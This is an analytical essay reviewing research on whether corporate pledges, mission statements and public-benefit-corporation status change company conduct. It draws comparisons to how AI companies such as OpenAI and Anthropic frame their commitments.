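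Chava, Du and Malakar looked at more specific talk and found in 2021 that companies that discussed environmental topics on calls with investors later released fewer toxic substances. Raghunandan and Rajgopal, who cite the result, point out that executives on these calls are often answering analysts' questions. Executives who expect the same analyst to ask again next quarter have a reason to act that people writing a mission statement don't have.

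### The pledge of 181 chief executives

On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of chief executives from many of America's largest companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. Since 1997 the group had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. In the 2019 statement, 181 chief executives promised to "deliver value to all" of their stakeholders, including customers, employees, suppliers and communities. The statement created no legal duties, but it is useful to researchers because so many companies adopted the same mission wording on the same day.

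*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examines the signatories' own documents. Raghunandan and Rajgopal examine the signatories' legal violations. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) examines whether the signatories left Russia after it invaded Ukraine, as well as their commercial ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance.

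| Study | Sample | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and Tallarita | 128 US public companies that signed in August 2019 | More than 600 governance documents, up to August 2021 | Almost no company changed its stated purpose | Documents may not reflect how a company treats people |
| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 141 signatories and 3,961 other companies, in 2018 and 2020 | Penalties for breaking federal laws | Signatories were 21.2 percentage points likelier to have a violation, and did not improve after signing | Short period; companies chose whether to sign |
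| Dammann and Lawrence | Signatories and other US public companies | Withdrawal from Russia; ESG scores | Signatories were slightly likelier to leave, and had higher scores, some of which improved | Scores may reward disclosure; companies chose whether to sign |

Almost 100 of the companies in Bebchuk and Tallarita's sample updated their governance guidelines after the pledge, and most of the updated guidelines explicitly reaffirmed that shareholders come first. Only one of the 128 companies made any relevant mention of stakeholders in its bylaws, which are legally binding, and none tied its directors' pay to a stakeholder goal. AI companies likewise leave their most specific promises out of the documents that bind their directors.

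This is good evidence that the companies did not intend to bind themselves, but weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can raise wages or cut pollution without changing its bylaws. Bebchuk and Tallarita had also argued before the study that the pledge was mostly public relations, though they published their archive of documents so that others could check their reading.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal come closer to measuring conduct. They took violations from a database compiled by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, which covers penalties of more than $5,000 from over 50 federal agencies. The signatories were unusually large companies, so comparing them directly with all other companies would have been misleading. The researchers instead weighted the non-signing companies so that, as a group, they resembled the signatories in size, profitability, debt, growth and several other respects.

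About 54% of the yearly observations in the weighted sample included at least one violation. The rate was 21.2 percentage points higher for signatories than for similar companies, which works out to roughly 65% and 44%. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. The signatories' carbon emissions were no lower than their peers', and sometimes higher.

Those figures describe what kind of company signed. To find out whether signing changed anything, the researchers compared how the records of signatories and their peers changed between 2018 and 2020. They found no statistically significant improvement among signatories relative to peers. They got the same result when they used two years on each side of the pledge, which matters because the pandemic made 2020 unusual. With only 141 signatories, they could have missed a small improvement, and they acknowledge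 that a later one remains possible.

*An assessment of the business roundtable's corporation purpose redefinition* also describes the gains for other stakeholders as "very limited" and reports that executive pay at the companies rose significantly in the years after the pledge. These findings support the sceptics, though the pledge did not necessarily cause the rise in pay.

Dammann and Lawrence reach a more favourable conclusion. They found that signatories had higher ESG scores in 2019 than other companies, and that signing predicted further improvement in the scores for treatment of employees and communities. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored signatories higher, but they interpret the scores differently. They argue, from their own and others' earlier research, that the scores mostly reflect how much a company discloses and are not correlated with its compliance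 record or emissions. On that view, a signatory's score may have risen only because the company disclosed more.

Federal penalties seem a better measure than ratings, since a company cannot improve its record by writing about it. But penalties cover only the violations that inspectors find, and famous companies may attract more inspections. Dammann and Lawrence's strongest evidence is the withdrawal from Russia, which does not depend on ratings and came more than two years after the pledge. But the difference was slight and concerns a single decision in an unusual crisis.

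### How often benefit corporations report, and how often anyone sues

A change of legal form ought to affect conduct more than a signature does, because it gives directors new duties. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, tested whether benefit corporations carried out one of the easiest of those duties, publishing a report on the good they had done. In July 2014 he started with all 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. He excluded 23 that had closed, merged or become inactive, leaving 100. He searched the websites of the 76 that had one and tried to contact the other 24.

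Eight of the 100 companies had a report, though Murray had expected between 30% and 60% to have one. Only two of the companies without a website replied, and both said they had not produced a report. Excluding the 22 companies that did not answer raised the rate only to about 10%.

Murray's figure is now 12 years old and comes from young companies, many of them probably small. One manager explained that her company was still "in pilot mode without revenue", apparently unaware that the law made no exception for that. An AI company with billions of dollars and a legal department would not have that excuse. The count also measures reporting, so a company could have done a lot of good without reporting it. Still, it shows that companies often ignore even a clear legal duty when nobody is likely to enforce it. Most states had set no specific penalty for failing to report, and a customer had no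 right to sue even over an admitted failure. OpenAI's duty to publish an annual mission report is stronger in this respect, because California's attorney general can enforce it.

Nobody could repeat Murray's count reliably for Delaware PBCs, including Anthropic, because Delaware lets them send their reports to stockholders alone. Lawsuits are the other visible sign that someone is using the law, but there is no known count of how many stockholders have sued a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. Written court decisions, a rough substitute, are very rare. Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013, and according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance there was no direct case law on it until *Drakes Landing* in 2026.

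Even that case was mainly about money. The disputed financing would have raised two investors' share of MPower Financing from about 25% to nearly 85% once they converted their debt into stock. The plaintiffs' main complaint was that the committee that approved it had not properly checked whether the company could get better terms elsewhere. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026) lists Educational Testing Service, a nonprofit that runs university entrance tests, and several investment funds among the plaintiffs. If a nonprofit with a stake in a student lender joins a lawsuit over financing terms, ordinary investors seem even less likely to sue over the mission.

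Delaware's courts have issued no known written decision on a claim that directors sacrificed the public benefit for profit. Directors may have balanced the interests well or settled complaints privately. But few people are allowed to sue, and the safe harbour protects directors well, so the lack of decisions is poor evidence that companies are keeping their word.

### Careful companies may choose careful words

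Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, adopt a mission or become a PBC. If those that do so already behave differently, comparing them with other companies will mix up the effect of the wording with the reasons for choosing it, a problem researchers call selection.

Suppose there are 100 AI companies. Fifty are careful and have a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and fifty are careless and have a 20% chance. Forty of the careful companies adopt a mission that mentions safety, but only ten of the careless ones do. On average, the 50 companies with the mission will have four accidents a year, a rate of 8%. The 50 without it will have 8.5, a rate of 17%. The companies with the safety mission have about half the accident rate of the others, even though in this example the wording has not changed any company's conduct.

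Selection can also work in the other direction. If companies with bad records sign pledges to repair their reputations, signatories will look worse than their peers even if the pledge makes them slightly better. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that some signatories may have wanted to divert attention from their records. Their comparison of changes over time partly addresses this by removing constant differences between companies. It would still mislead if companies signed when they were about to change anyway, for example because a new chief executive had already decided to cut pollution.

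Selection is less of a problem for Dammann and Lawrence, because they treat the pledge as a signal. In their account, a chief executive who signs and then breaks the pledge risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. That risk is higher for someone who never intended to keep it, so honest executives are more likely to sign. An investor can therefore learn something from the signature even if signing changes nobody's behaviour. The argument is reasonable, but the signal is evidence only about the people who sent it, so a mission that truthfully expressed the views of a company's founders in 2015 may reveal little about the managers who run it ten years later.

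To tell whether mission wording or legal form changes conduct, researchers would need to study companies that did not choose their own. For example, one state might turn every large company incorporated there into a benefit corporation while a neighbouring state did not. If serious workplace injuries then fell from 10 to 7 per 1,000 workers in the first state and from 10 to 9 in the second, the estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of two injuries per 1,000 workers. The estimate would be sound if injury rates in the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, and if few companies moved their incorporation to avoid the law.

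Many states have passed constituency statutes, which are milder than benefit-corporation laws and let directors consider employees, customers and others besides shareholders. Companies already incorporated in those states received this permission whether they wanted it or not. Murray explains that most of these statutes only permit directors to consider other interests, while benefit-corporation laws generally require it. A study of constituency statutes would therefore test the effect of permission rather than duty. It could also be biased if local companies had lobbied for the law, since they would then have chosen it indirectly.

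A researcher could also compare companies whose stockholders narrowly approved a conversion to a PBC with companies whose stockholders narrowly rejected one. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference in conduct would more plausibly come from the legal form. It would be hard to find enough close votes, because boards rarely propose a conversion they expect stockholders to reject.

### Pressure from staff, customers and critics

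A mission statement could change a company's decisions in ways that don't show up in court records or penalties. An attractive mission may draw staff who believe in it, and managers may then hesitate to do something that would make those staff leave. Outsiders may also quote the mission back at the company until it gives in.

Two studies give some support to the part about staff. The Lazaridis Institute, a management research centre in Canada, describes a study of 83 large North American firms in which mission statements affected performance mainly through employees' behaviour, and only when employees felt connected to the mission. *Mission statements and performance in non-profit organisations* also reports a positive relationship between the two, which depends on how emotionally committed staff are. Neither study measured whether staff stopped managers from breaking a promise. The relationship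 may also arise because success makes employees more committed.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal summarise two further studies of employees' beliefs. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim found in 2019 that companies later performed better if their employees felt more strongly that their work was meaningful. A follow-up by Gartenberg and Serafeim found that this sense of meaning was weaker at publicly traded companies. This may be a concern for Anthropic now that it is listed, and for OpenAI if it follows, though the result does not show that listing itself weakens employees' beliefs.

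Google's two disputes with its staff cannot show how much difference the wording made. Employees won the dispute over Project Maven before Google had any AI Principles for them to cite. They lost the one over the Pentagon deal after Google had removed the weapons exclusion, but far fewer of them were protesting by then.

In a Columbia Business School article, Rajgopal argues that pressure from customers is the best remaining option as long as nobody can enforce companies' pledges, and he cites the boycotts of Nike over child labour as a success. His argument is an opinion rather than a measurement. The Nike example also shows the value of information more than of mission wording. People boycotted Nike because they had learned about its factories, but customers can seldom find out how an AI company tests its models.

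Bebchuk and Tallarita provide the best record of critics using a public statement to press companies. Shareholders of 26 companies that signed the 2019 pledge filed proposals that asked about, or sought, changes to carry it out. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, either trying to keep them off the ballot or recommending a vote against them. The pledge did very little to help these shareholders change policy, but in response most of the companies explicitly stated that signing had not required any change in how they treated stakeholders. OpenAI's critics are trying something similar when they ask it to confirm that it still stands by the stop-and-assist clause.
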